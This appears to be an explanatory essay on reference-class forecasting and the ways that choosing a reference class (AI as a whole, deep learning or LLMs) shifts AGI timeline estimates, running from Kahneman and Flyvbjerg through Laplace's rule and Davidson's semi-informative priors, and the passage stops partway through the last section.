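# How the choice of reference class shapes disagreement in AI forecasting

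## Reference classes and how forecasts are made from them

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses as evidence about a new case, and the base rate is how often an outcome occurred among them. For example, an insurer estimating how likely a customer is to die within a year looks up what share of similar customers died within a year. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) do the same when they compare AI with earlier technologies, scientific projects or years of AI research. They disagree, often by decades, about when AI will match humans across most cognitive work, a level called artificial general intelligence (AGI), partly because they choose different cases for comparison.

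A forecaster can reach very different dates for AGI without learning anything new about AI, just by changing the year she counts from. Suppose that in 2026 she uses the crude rule that a search that has failed for some number of years has an even chance of succeeding within that many more. AI has been a named field since 1956, so seventy years without AGI give an even chance of reaching it by 2096. If she counts only from about 2012, when a technique called deep learning took over the field, the same rule gives 2040. If she counts from 2018, when OpenAI released the first of its GPT language models, it gives 2034.

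Her starting dates correspond to categories that nest inside one another. AI is the broadest, and includes programs that follow hand-written rules as well as programs that learn from data. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks, which are made of many layers of simple, connected units that can be adjusted. A large language model (LLM) is a deep-learning system that engineers train first to predict text and often train further to reason and act. The forecaster's target is the event she is forecasting, including the kinds of system that would count as achieving it, so she has to decide which of these categories would count. For example, an AGI built on a technique that nobody has invented yet would fulfil a forecast about AI but falsify one about LLMs.

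Forecasting from the record of similar cases is called the outside view, and forecasting from the details of the case itself is called the inside view. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the terms, and Kahneman traced the distinction to a project of his own that went badly.

### From past cases to a number

In the 1970s Kahneman assembled a team to write a curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, as Kahneman recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he asked each member to write down privately how long the team would need to finish a draft. The answers clustered around two years and ranged from one and a half to two and a half. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, to think of other teams that had started from scratch and to picture them at the same stage. Fox said that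 about 40% of those teams had never finished and that, as far as he could recall, the rest had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and completed the book eight years later, but by then the ministry had lost interest and nobody ever used it.

Fox knew the relevant history, yet his own private estimate fell within the optimistic range. He and his colleagues extrapolated from the chapters they had already written, which were easier than the rest, and did not allow for the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies that later stalled the work. No one could have listed those events in advance, but the record of other teams reflected such delays.

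Kahneman calls the figures from the class a baseline prediction, the prediction one would make knowing only the category a case belongs to. Details of the case are then reasons to adjust it. He does not treat the story as proof, writing that the close match between Fox's range and the eight years was surely a fluke. He argues only that a well-chosen class gives a rough idea of the answer.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large construction projects, turned the idea into a procedure for planners. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out these steps:

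1. Identify a class of past, similar projects, broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new one.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class, for instance how far each project overran its budget.
3. Compare the new project with the distribution to find its most likely outcome.

Kahneman and Tversky had also suggested, in 1979, how to combine the class with an expert's estimate. The forecaster moves the estimate towards the class average, and moves it further the less reliable such experts have been. If m is the class average, x the expert's estimate and r the correlation between such estimates and actual outcomes, a simple version of the corrected forecast is m + r(x − m). For the curriculum team, x is 2 years and m is about 8.5 years, the middle of Fox's range. A correlation of 1 would leave the estimate at 2 years, 0 would replace it with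 8.5, and 0.3 would give about 6.5. That last forecast still applies only to teams that finish, and 40% of the teams in the class did not.

Flyvbjerg's procedure was first used in practice in 2004, on a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi had built the reference class with experts from the UK Department for Transport, according to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). The promoters put the base cost at £255 million and asked for about £320 million, which included an allowance for contingencies. In the class of past rail projects, four in five had overrun by no more than 57%. To be 80% sure of staying within budget, a reviewer therefore multiplied £255 million by 1.57 and got £400 million. The forecast led to a re-evaluation of the tram line.

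The 2004 forecast can be compared only loosely with the eventual outcome, because it covered the second line alone and the city went on to build a different scheme. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018) found in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* that this scheme ended 52% over its estimate in real terms. The project's planners had estimated a 90% chance that any overrun would stay within 15%, using the usual method of listing what might go wrong and having experts guess the likelihood and cost of each item. An overrun of 52% was not exceptional among 63 earlier light-rail projects, where the extreme cases began at 143%. Flyvbjerg designed the method he was helping to assess, so this is not an independent test, but the gap between 15% and 52% is large.

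The choice of class matters even here, in a field with decades of records. In Flyvbjerg's data, road projects overran their budgets by 20.4% on average, bridges and tunnels by 33.8%, and rail projects by 44.7%. For a tram with a base cost of £255 million, the rail average gives a forecast of about £369 million and the road average about £307 million. Few people would class a tram with roads, so the ambiguity does little harm. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) reports that planners have since used the method on many other projects, including London's £16 billion Crossrail railway. It also acknowledges that the right class is harder to choose when precedents are scarce, as with new and unfamiliar technologies.

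### How well the method works

Some of the supporting evidence comes from small experiments. In one that Flyvbjerg describes, new college students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers, which cannot be true of a whole group. When researchers first asked a second group about their own and their peers' entrance scores, the average rating fell by 20%, which reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it. The students already knew the scores, just as Fox had known the history of the other teams.

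A much larger test took place in forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, randomly assigned volunteers to a control group or a training course of less than an hour. The course taught them, among other things, to look for comparison classes (another name for reference classes) and to start from base rates. Each year the forecasters could choose among 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. The researchers graded them with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible), and a forecaster who gives 80% to an event that then occurs scores 0.08. Trained forecasters' scores were 6 to 11% better than the control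 group's in each of the four years.

It is less clear how much of this gain came from reference classes. In the first year, the researchers also tested a course on thinking through scenarios, which improved scores by 11%, compared with 10% for the course centred on reference classes. They merged the two courses from the second year. More specific evidence comes from the fourth year, when trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of ten principles they had used in explaining a forecast. Across 6,714 explanations, the use of reference classes was the only principle associated with significantly better accuracy. This is a correlation in self-reported data, and forecasters may have used reference classes mainly on questions where good ones existed, which may also have been more predictable.

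The evidence from random assignment supports the course as a whole, while the evidence for reference classes in particular is a correlation. Both findings concern questions about governments, treaties and weapons tests that resolved within months. For many of these questions, a diligent person could find a series of earlier cases to count.

### The reference class problem

The reference class problem is that a single case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and there is no agreed rule for choosing among them. The logician John Venn illustrated it in the nineteenth century by asking how long a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis could expect to live. The man belongs both to the class of fifty-year-old Englishmen and to the class of people with tuberculosis, and the two classes have different death rates.

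Hans Reichenbach, the twentieth-century philosopher who named reference classes, proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A forecast about a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis should therefore use records of such men, if reliable ones exist, rather than records of all Englishmen. The rule works well when the candidate classes are nested, but it fails when they merely overlap. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes a philosophers' example in which a thousand people attended a rodeo and only ten paid. The attendees included ten Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred attended, and he is both a Scout and a Canadian. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% if he is classed as an attendee, 10% if he is classed as a Scout, and 33% if he is classed as a Canadian. Reichenbach's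 rule eliminates the class of all attendees, but it cannot decide between Scouts and Canadians because neither group contains the other. It also cannot use the narrower class of Canadian Scouts, because Alfred is the only one on record.

Narrowing a class also leaves fewer cases to estimate from. If 40% of the projects in a class of 20 failed, sampling error leaves the underlying failure rate anywhere between about 19% and 61%. With 2,000 projects the range shrinks to between 38% and 42%, but a collection that large will include many projects that have little to do with the new one. Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest that 20 to 30 projects are enough to begin with. A class whose members must resemble the new case in every respect is empty. David Manheim, a superforecaster (a person with a top record in geopolitical forecasting tournaments), runs into this problem in the essay *Multitudinous outside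 views* when he asks how long the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un will live. North Korean men have a life expectancy of 68. Kim's brother died at 46, his father at 70 and his grandfather at 82. Dictators seem a better comparison. Dictators of small nuclear powers who know that Libya's Muammar Gaddafi died after giving up his weapons programme seem better still, but Kim is the only member of that class.

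Manheim concludes that reference classes depend on models of the world. A demographer groups Kim with men of his age and a political scientist groups him with autocrats, because each has a theory about what kills people like him. If that is right, the outside view always relies partly on the inside view, since forecasters make a judgment about causes when they decide which cases are similar. Manheim advises consulting several classes. Deciding how much weight each deserves also takes judgment.

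The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability that is useful as a guide. Frequentists define a probability as the share of cases with some outcome, so they need a class of cases. On the classical definition, a probability is the number of favourable possibilities divided by the number of all equally likely ones, and someone has to choose the set of possibilities. Others treat probability as the tendency of a physical set-up to produce a result, and they must say which features define the set-up. Subjectivists seem to avoid the problem, since they define probability as a person's degree of belief, and a person can believe something to degree 0.3 without thinking of any class.

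Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) point to this option for events that have no reference class, such as a war with North Korea. It lets forecasters state a number and revise it as evidence arrives. Hájek objects that if the beliefs need only be consistent with one another, there is no reason to prefer 0.3 to 0.7, and if they must also fit observed frequencies, the believer has to choose which frequencies to fit. He proposed treating conditional probabilities as basic. Venn's Englishman then has one probability of dying given that he is fifty and another given that he is consumptive, but no unconditional probability of dying. This removes the contradiction, though a doctor or an insurer still has to decide which probability to act on.

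### Choosing a class when data are plentiful

When there are many records, statisticians can choose between reference classes by checking how accurate each would have been in the past. Theising, Wied and Ziggel (2022) did this for sales growth in *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth*, using records of 21,808 US firms from 1950 to 2019. For each firm in each year, they found earlier firms that were similar on one measure, such as profit margin, and used the distribution of those firms' later growth as the forecast. They then checked where the firm's actual growth fell in that distribution. If the classes are good, a tenth of firms should fall in the lowest tenth of their distributions, half in the lower half, and so on. For growth over one year, the best measure was the change in a firm's operating margin over the previous six years. With that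 measure, the shares of firms differed from these targets by only 0.17 percentage points on average.

Grouping firms by industry, as analysts normally do, gave the worst results for growth over one, three and five years, and did better only over ten. An obvious similarity between firms, such as both making steel, was therefore a poor guide to their growth. Theising (2024), in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*, matched firms on several measures at once and improved the results by a further 38 to 71%, depending on the forecast horizon. Both studies assume that the relationship between a firm's features and its later growth stays much the same from one period to the next.

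Two forecasting models may both fit all the evidence and still disagree about many individuals. Roth and Tolbert describe a way to reconcile them. Suppose two models predict which patients will return to hospital, and their predictions often differ by more than five percentage points. Among the patients on whom they differ this much, an analyst takes either those to whom the first model gives the higher risk or those to whom it gives the lower risk, whichever group is larger. The models' average predictions for this group are more than five points apart, so at least one average must differ from the share of patients who actually returned. The analyst corrects a model whose average was wrong, which also makes it more accurate overall, and repeats the comparison. In their worked example, about 34,000 data points are enough to bring two reasonably accurate models within five points of each other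 for 95% of patients. Two well-supported models therefore cannot go on disagreeing about a large share of a population, though they can still disagree about a particular patient, and no amount of this kind of data will resolve that disagreement.

A forecast of AGI resembles the question about the one patient. There are no past arrivals of AGI to count, so the forecaster has to borrow cases from elsewhere, such as other inventions, scientific goals, economic transformations, or years of AI research that ended without AGI. She can test how well a borrowed class predicts its own members, for example by using earlier inventions to predict later ones, but this doesn't show whether AGI belongs in the class, which is usually the point in dispute. Manheim expects that even the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, both veteran writers on the subject, would choose quite different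 classes for AI. The assumption of stability is also doubtful. If the field's turn to deep learning changed how quickly effort produces progress, the years before 2012 may be poor evidence about the years since, and another change of technique could make the record since 2012 a poor guide to later years.

Reference classes can still help with forecasting AGI, since a forecaster who ignores them needs some other basis for her numbers, but she should expect much less from them than a transport planner can. Flyvbjerg himself notes that the outside view may miss outcomes without precedent, and people who expect AGI to transform the economy are predicting such an outcome.

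### The dispute over the term "outside view"

Writers on AI have come to use “outside view” for more than forecasting from reference classes. In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo listed the things he had heard people call an outside view. They included extending a trend, averaging the results of several methods, deferring to experts or markets, correcting for a suspected bias by a guessed amount, and distrusting any claim that sounds like science fiction. One well-known model of AI timelines appeared both on this list and on his list of inside views. He estimated that only about a fifth of uses involved reference classes. He counted Tom Davidson's work on AI timelines, which uses four reference classes, among the proper uses.

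He complained that people who merely find AGI implausible can call that feeling an outside view, and so claim support from studies that favor forecasting by counting outcomes in similar cases. He also objected to the idea that forecasters must rely on the outside view because no one has ever seen AGI take off. He thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work far better if there had been many such events to learn from. He recommended that people stop using the terms "inside view" and "outside view" and name the method they mean, whether that is a reference class, an analogy, a trend or an intuition. The EA Forum reference entry *Inside vs. outside view* lists other uses of the terms, including the contrast between what a person thinks on her own and what she thinks after allowing for other people's opinions.

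Critics of the proposal replied that most items on the list belong together because they are all statistical reasoning from similar cases. Someone who extends a trend treats past years as a guide to the next, and someone who defers to experts relies on how often such experts have been right. One reviewer of Kokotajlo's essay distinguished looking for patterns from looking for mechanisms, and thought the old labels suited this distinction. Another thought people should say more precisely what they mean, and reported that the slogan had tended to make conversations worse.

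In the looser usage, even a few past impressions can serve as a reference class. Some forecasters reasoned that AI had reached insect-level intelligence at about the time computers reached the power of an insect's brain, and that human-level AI should therefore arrive with human-level computing power. Sceptics could answer that able people had likened earlier AI to insects too. The roboticist Hans Moravec did so for the machines of the 1980s, and in 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom said much the same of AI in the 1970s. These earlier impressions give some reason for caution about the newest one, but they are weak evidence, because Bostrom may have been half joking and a careful comparison of AI with real insects would deserve more trust than an offhand remark.

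The critics are right that these methods are related, but one method's track record doesn't show that another is accurate. Chang and colleagues tested forecasting training on geopolitical questions that were soon resolved, and Flyvbjerg's corrections rest on dozens of completed projects. A forecaster who compares AGI with four or five earlier inventions is reasoning in a similar way, but with far fewer cases and weaker grounds for calling them similar.

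## Forecasting LLMs, deep learning or AI as a whole

A forecaster can use "LLM", "deep learning" or "AI" to name either her target or her reference class. Broadening the target affects the forecast differently from broadening the reference class.

As a target, a broader category can only raise the probability. Because the three categories nest, an LLM that reached AGI in 2040 would fulfil a forecast about any of them. For any date T, therefore:

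P(an LLM reaches AGI by T) ≤ P(a deep-learning system does) ≤ P(AI of any kind does)

LLMs are a kind of AI, so someone who gives LLMs a 40% chance of reaching a given milestone by 2040 must give AI as a whole at least 40%, even if she expects little from the rest of the field.

The record of AI as a whole includes long periods when researchers made little headway, so a forecaster who relies on it will usually expect slower progress than one who looks only at LLMs. One forecaster got an even chance of AGI by 2096 when she counted from 1956 (AI as a whole), by 2040 when she counted from 2012 (deep learning), and by 2034 when she counted from 2018 (LLMs). These dates are rival estimates of when AGI of any kind will arrive, so she has to decide which record to trust. They cannot be separate forecasts for AI, deep learning and LLMs, because if LLMs had an even chance of reaching AGI by 2034,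 AI as a whole would have at least an even chance by then too.

People on both sides of the debate draw conclusions about AI as a whole from evidence about LLMs, or the reverse. A sceptic may argue that LLMs cannot reach AGI and that AGI must therefore be decades away. This follows only if any replacement for LLMs will be slow to arrive. An optimist may argue that AI has got past every obstacle so far, so LLMs will get past theirs. But the field overcame some of its obstacles by abandoning the technique that was stuck, as when researchers gave up on writing rules by hand and turned to programs that learn. That history is a reason for optimism about AI as a whole, but it also gives some reason to doubt that any single technique will get past its obstacles.

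Forecasters can also be right to use a broad record for a narrow target. Seventy years without AGI may be good evidence about LLMs if whatever held back earlier programs also holds back LLMs. But the forecaster has to argue that they share this obstacle, because the shared name "AI" does not establish it.

### Splitting the forecast by technique

Separating the current technique from whatever might replace it makes the missing claims visible:

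P(AGI by T) = P(current technique succeeds by T) + P(it does not) × P(a successor succeeds by T, given that it does not)

If p is the chance that the current technique succeeds and q is the chance that a successor succeeds if the current one doesn't, the total chance of success is p + (1 − p)q. Suppose three people estimate the chance of AGI by 2045 and treat LLMs as the current technique. Ada thinks LLMs may well be enough. Ben thinks they are close to hopeless but expects something better soon. Cleo doubts LLMs and expects the search for a replacement to be slow.

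| Forecaster | LLMs succeed by 2045 (p) | A successor does, if LLMs do not (q) | AGI by 2045 | Share of that total due to LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 50% | 20% | 60% | 83% |
| Ben | 5% | 50% | 52.5% | 10% |
| Cleo | 10% | 20% | 28% | 36% |

Ada and Ben are 45 points apart on LLMs but only 7.5 points apart on AI. Ben and Cleo would be on the same side in a public debate about LLMs, yet Ben thinks AGI by 2045 is nearly twice as likely as Cleo does. Someone's scepticism about LLMs is therefore weak evidence of when they expect AGI.

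The split also helps with choosing reference classes. The record of LLMs bears most directly on p. Nobody can measure the progress of a technique that does not exist yet, so the forecaster has to estimate q from the longer history of AI, looking at how often researchers have found a better technique and how long it took to mature. Even that history is short and hard to count, and it matters most to sceptics, because raising q by ten points adds 9.5 points to Ben's total but only five to Ada's.

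Estimating q is harder than it looks because q is conditional on LLMs having failed. Two more decades of failure would suggest that AGI is harder than people had thought, which lowers q, but would also push money and researchers towards other approaches, which raises it. LLMs that fall short of AGI could still write code and run experiments for researchers looking for a successor. A forecaster who rates LLMs highly as research assistants should therefore probably have a higher q than one who thinks them useless, even if both give the same p.

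The target date also matters, because a successor has to be invented, developed and trained at scale. If the date is two or three years away, q should be close to zero and nearly all the probability has to come from the current technique. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how language models' own values influence their answers, reproduces a model's reasoning that includes this point. The model was estimating the chance that AGI would come before 2035 mainly through the current paradigm. It multiplied the chance of AGI before 2035 by the chance that LLM scaling would be the main cause if AGI came. This is another way to calculate p, and in Ada's case 60% × 83% gives the same 50%.

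### What the AAAI survey asked

The most widely quoted evidence that researchers doubt LLMs comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. AAAI (2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field and received 475 responses. in the survey, 76% of respondents rated "scaling up current AI approaches" as "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

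That wording refers to scaling and to current approaches of every kind. News reports changed both parts. TechSpot described the question as being about adding computing power and data to current models. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, left out scaling and replaced "current AI approaches" with language models. A researcher who expects LLMs to reach AGI after a few new ideas about training could still answer that scaling alone is unlikely to do it, and readers of the headline would then take her for a sceptic about language models.

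The answer also gives no date. Ben and Cleo would both have been among the 76%, even though one of them thinks AGI by 2045 is more likely than not. The result is some evidence that p is low, at least for scaling without new ideas, but it is no evidence about q. Another of the survey's findings on AGI, which van der Weij picked out in an online summary, was that 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly, but this has no bearing on timing either.

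The mix of respondents is a reason for caution. Two thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. They also chose which themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. Another widely repeated figure comes from the reasoning section, where 61.8% thought that human-level reasoning would need at least half of its techniques to be symbolic, manipulating explicit rules and logic. The Decoder reported this as the view of over 60% of researchers, but only about 160 people, a third of those surveyed, expressed it.

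AAAI published the report in March 2025, so its respondents were judging systems from early 2025 or earlier. Their doubts may have changed since.

### The case against LLMs, and the case for them

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning. He ran AI research at Meta for 12 years, then left to found AMI Labs, a company based on the view that LLMs are the wrong route. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his argument at a Paris conference in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the largest chatbot learns from all the text online. *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, covers the fuller case he made in Seoul in October. LLMs work by predicting the next word, and LeCun accepts that this is very effective for programming and mathematics, where sequences are fairly predictable, but most information about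 the physical world is much less predictable. He said that a teenager can learn to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that drives itself in all conditions. He wants to build "world models", which would learn physical and causal regularities and use them to predict the results of actions.

How much this argument counts against AGI depends on how AGI is defined. If AGI has to drive cars and handle objects, the gap LeCun describes is central. If it has to match humans across most cognitive work, a system could be poor at driving and still qualify. Programming and mathematics are also a large part of the work that would lead to better AI. LeCun's alternative also uses neural networks, so if he is right, forecasts of AGI from LLMs would fail, but forecasts of AGI from deep learning could still succeed.

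Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning, made a different complaint in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, that LLMs lack goals (金, 2026, *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*). Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results, so that it learns from the consequences of its actions. Engineers instead train LLMs to behave as people do, Sutton said, and without a reward LLMs cannot judge whether their own behaviour is good or bad. He added that good human data is running out, whereas a system that learns from experience produces more data as it improves. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he also objects that today's models stop learning when their training ends, and says that LLMs amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

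Sutton is acting on this view. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left programmer John Carmack's company to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. His dates are not especially distant, though. *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化* (胡, 2026) records him telling an audience that AGI might need another five, ten or even twenty years. In an interview, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), he cited 2040 as the industry's median estimate and said the true date could be ten years earlier or twenty years later. Sutton's position is much closer to Ben's than to Cleo's.

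François Chollet, who created the ARC series of reasoning tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By this definition, a model trained on vast amounts of relevant data can perform very well without being very intelligent, because its skill comes mostly from the data. He favours combining deep learning with a search through possible programs. OpenAI's o3, an LLM trained to reason at length, scored about 76% on the first ARC test in December 2024, against 5% for the earlier GPT-4o. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to unfamiliar tasks, but attributed this to a new method. He guessed that o3 was searching through possible chains of reasoning, and wrote that no amount of extra computing would have got the same result from GPT-4.

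Defenders of scaling rely on scaling laws. These describe how a language model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as researchers train it with more computing power and data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, lists these laws among the forecasting inputs that carry real predictive signal. It also notes that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the top AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years. That leaves little time for a new technique to replace the current one, so most of the probability they give to AGI by then has to come from something close to the current technique. Google DeepMind likewise plans its safety work on the assumption that the current paradigm continues.

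*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of building AGI from systems of AI agents, cites some stronger statements. DeepMind researchers wrote in 2022 that scaling data, computing power and model size could produce an agent able to do many tasks and learn more with little extra data. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that LLMs had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, which leaves little to forecast for people who accept such a loose definition.

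The paper's objection to pure scaling draws on the same laws. In a curve that OpenAI researchers fitted in 2020, ten times as much computing reduces the error by about 11%, and reducing it by another 11% takes ten times as much again. Defenders of scaling can cite how reliable the improvement is, while critics can cite how fast the required computing grows. The law can't settle this disagreement because it describes errors in predicting text, and nobody knows what level of error would correspond to AGI. Small reductions in error might bring large gains in ability or hardly any.

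Of these arguments, Sutton's point about continual learning and LeCun's about the physical world seem the hardest to answer with scaling alone, since both describe something that training on more text may not supply. But neither rules out adding what is missing to an LLM. The result might or might not still count as an LLM.

### Where one technique ends and another begins

Developers now take a model trained to predict text, train it further by reinforcement learning, and connect it to tools and to memory that lasts between sessions. A forecaster could call this the same technique, because the network and the initial training are unchanged, or a different one, because the model no longer learns only by imitating people. It also gets a reward when its program runs or its answer is correct, which is much of what Sutton said LLMs lacked.

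In Shanghai, Sutton cited two DeepMind systems, AlphaGo and AlphaProof, as evidence that learning from experience works. AlphaGo has no language model, but AlphaProof, which proves mathematical theorems, combines a pretrained one with reinforcement learning. If a descendant of AlphaProof reached AGI, Sutton and the defenders of LLMs could both say they had been right. *Value Leakage* reproduces reasoning with the same difficulty, over whether a hybrid that absorbed enough new ideas would count as LLM scaling or as a paradigm shift.

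The practical way to define a forecast's target is to write a rule in advance for what counts. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has an unusually careful rule for its question *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* The transformer is the network design behind most LLMs, and its central mechanism, attention, lets each part of an input draw on the other parts. Under the rule, a system counts as a transformer if it combines information across the input mainly through attention. The market probability was 44% in February 2026, assuming AGI arrives before 2049. This figure therefore estimates transformers' share of AGI's probability, like the last column of the table above, and doesn't measure how likely AGI is.

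The rule is clear, but it depends only on architecture, so it would classify some cases oddly. A system that learned continually from its own experience, as Sutton wants, would count as a transformer if it was built on attention, while an ordinary chatbot trained on text would not if it used some other design. Forecasters who disagree about training therefore need a different rule.

The choice of rule should not change a forecaster's overall probability of AGI, and if it does, the forecaster has made a mistake. Suppose Ada's 60% consists of 25% for plain LLMs, 25% for LLMs with reinforcement learning, tools and memory, and 10% for everything else. If the hybrids count as LLMs, her p is 50% and her q is 20%. If they count as a successor, her p falls to 25% and her q rises to about 47%, because 35 of the remaining 75 points now belong to successors. Both versions give a total of 60%.

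A forecaster who wants to extend the record of LLMs to a modified system has to ask whether the modification changes how quickly effort turns into progress. If reinforcement learning changed that rate, the earlier record may mislead her, even though everyone still calls the systems LLMs. Otherwise, she can keep using the record, whatever the systems are called.

### Two forecasts of a change

In January 2019 *MIT Technology Review* published *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019), which suggested that the era of deep learning might soon end. The magazine downloaded the abstract of every paper in the AI section of a large online archive up to November 2018 and tracked which words became more or less common. Words such as "logic" and "rule" declined around the turn of the century as researchers moved from hand-written knowledge to machine learning. Mentions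 of neural networks rose from the early 2010s, after a deep-learning system won a 2012 image-recognition contest by more than ten percentage points. Those of reinforcement learning then grew quickly in the last few years of the data.

The forecast came from a longer pattern. Hao assigned a dominant technique to each decade: neural networks in the late 1950s and the 1960s, symbolic methods in the 1970s, knowledge-based systems in the 1980s, Bayesian networks in the 1990s, support vector machines in the 2000s, and neural networks again in the 2010s. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told her that the 2020s should be no different.

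On this list the dominant technique changed from each decade to the next, five times in all, which makes another change look almost certain. But the paper count supports only part of the list, since the archive's AI section began in 1993. It also shows no clear winner in the 1990s or 2000s, which Hao describes as decades of steady competition between several methods. The number of changes also depends on how finely one divides the techniques. Symbolic methods and knowledge-based systems both relied on explicit rules, while the other four entries all learn from data. With only those two categories, the dominant category changed only twice.

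Nearly eight years later, deep learning is still dominant. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) describes it as the technology that underpins today's AI boom. Domingos's forecast covers the whole decade, so it has three years left, but the word "soon" now looks wrong. The analysis was more accurate about reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train LLMs. Someone who regards LLMs as a different technique from the image-recognition networks of the 2010s could say that the 2020s brought the expected change. Whether the forecast was right depends on whether it was about deep learning as a whole or the kind that led the field in 2019.

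The other attempt is a bet between two machine-learning researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, about a much narrower category. Manifold's *Is attention all you need?* reproduces the terms. The proposition is that on 1 January 2027 a "Transformer-like" model will still have the best results on most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing. In early December 2026 the bet had less than four weeks to run. Manifold's play-money market put the transformer's chances at 64% in April 2026. On a similar question that the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) had opened, 19 forecasters put them at 98% in October 2025.

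Unlike the 2019 forecast, this bet has a date and a measurable outcome, but "Transformer-like" is vague. A design that kept some attention and replaced the rest might or might not qualify, and a successor that grew out of the transformer could well count as a win for the transformer. A win also wouldn't mean that the search for better designs is over. In *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, Dubach quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as betting that researchers will find a new architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on the networks before them. Such an architecture would be a change of technique for anyone forecasting transformers, but it could easily be a continuation of the same technique for anyone forecasting LLMs or deep learning.

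The bet also tests only the network's architecture. One Manifold trader who had bet against the transformer later sold, explaining that he now expected researchers to focus on better reinforcement learning and largely stop looking for new architectures. If he is right, the transformer can win on 1 January even though developers now train it very differently from when the two researchers made their bet.

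## Estimating AGI from years of failed attempts

The crude rule that gave even odds of AGI by 2096, 2040 or 2034 is a rounded version of a formula by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, according to someone who knows only that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Under these assumptions, the probability is (N + 1)/(N + 2). This is the same as adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and taking the share of days with a sunrise. Without the imaginary days, that share would be 100%, which is unreasonable after only three days.

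With AGI, every year so far has been a failure. After N such years, Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of 1/(N + 2) that the next year succeeds and (N + 1)/(N + 2) that it fails too. To find the chance of n more failures in a row, a forecaster multiplies the yearly chances, and nearly everything cancels:

(N + 1)/(N + 2) × (N + 2)/(N + 3) × … × (N + n)/(N + n + 1) = (N + 1)/(N + n + 1)

The chance of success within n years is therefore n/(N + n + 1). It reaches one half when n is N + 1, one year more than the crude rule gives.

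Davidson (2021) applied this rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counted 64 years of failure from 1956 to 2020 and calculated a probability of 16/81, or about 20%, that AGI would be developed in the 16 years to 2036.

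He then argued that this figure is too high. By the same rule, the researchers who founded the field in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years, though ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed so fast. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long an attempt lasts. It falls to 83% if each attempt lasts two years and rises to 99% if each lasts a month. Davidson compares this reasoning to guessing that a building will stand for another month because it has stood for one so far. Anyone who knows about buildings expects it to last much longer, but Laplace's rule cannot incorporate that knowledge.

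### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson's solution was to keep Laplace's method but let the forecaster choose four inputs that Laplace's rule fixes or leaves unexamined:

- The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success on the first attempt, before anyone has seen a failure. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes determines how fast the forecaster loses confidence as failures accumulate. Laplace's rule uses one.
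- The start date is the point before which failures say very little about later chances.
- The trial definition says what counts as one attempt, such as a calendar year.

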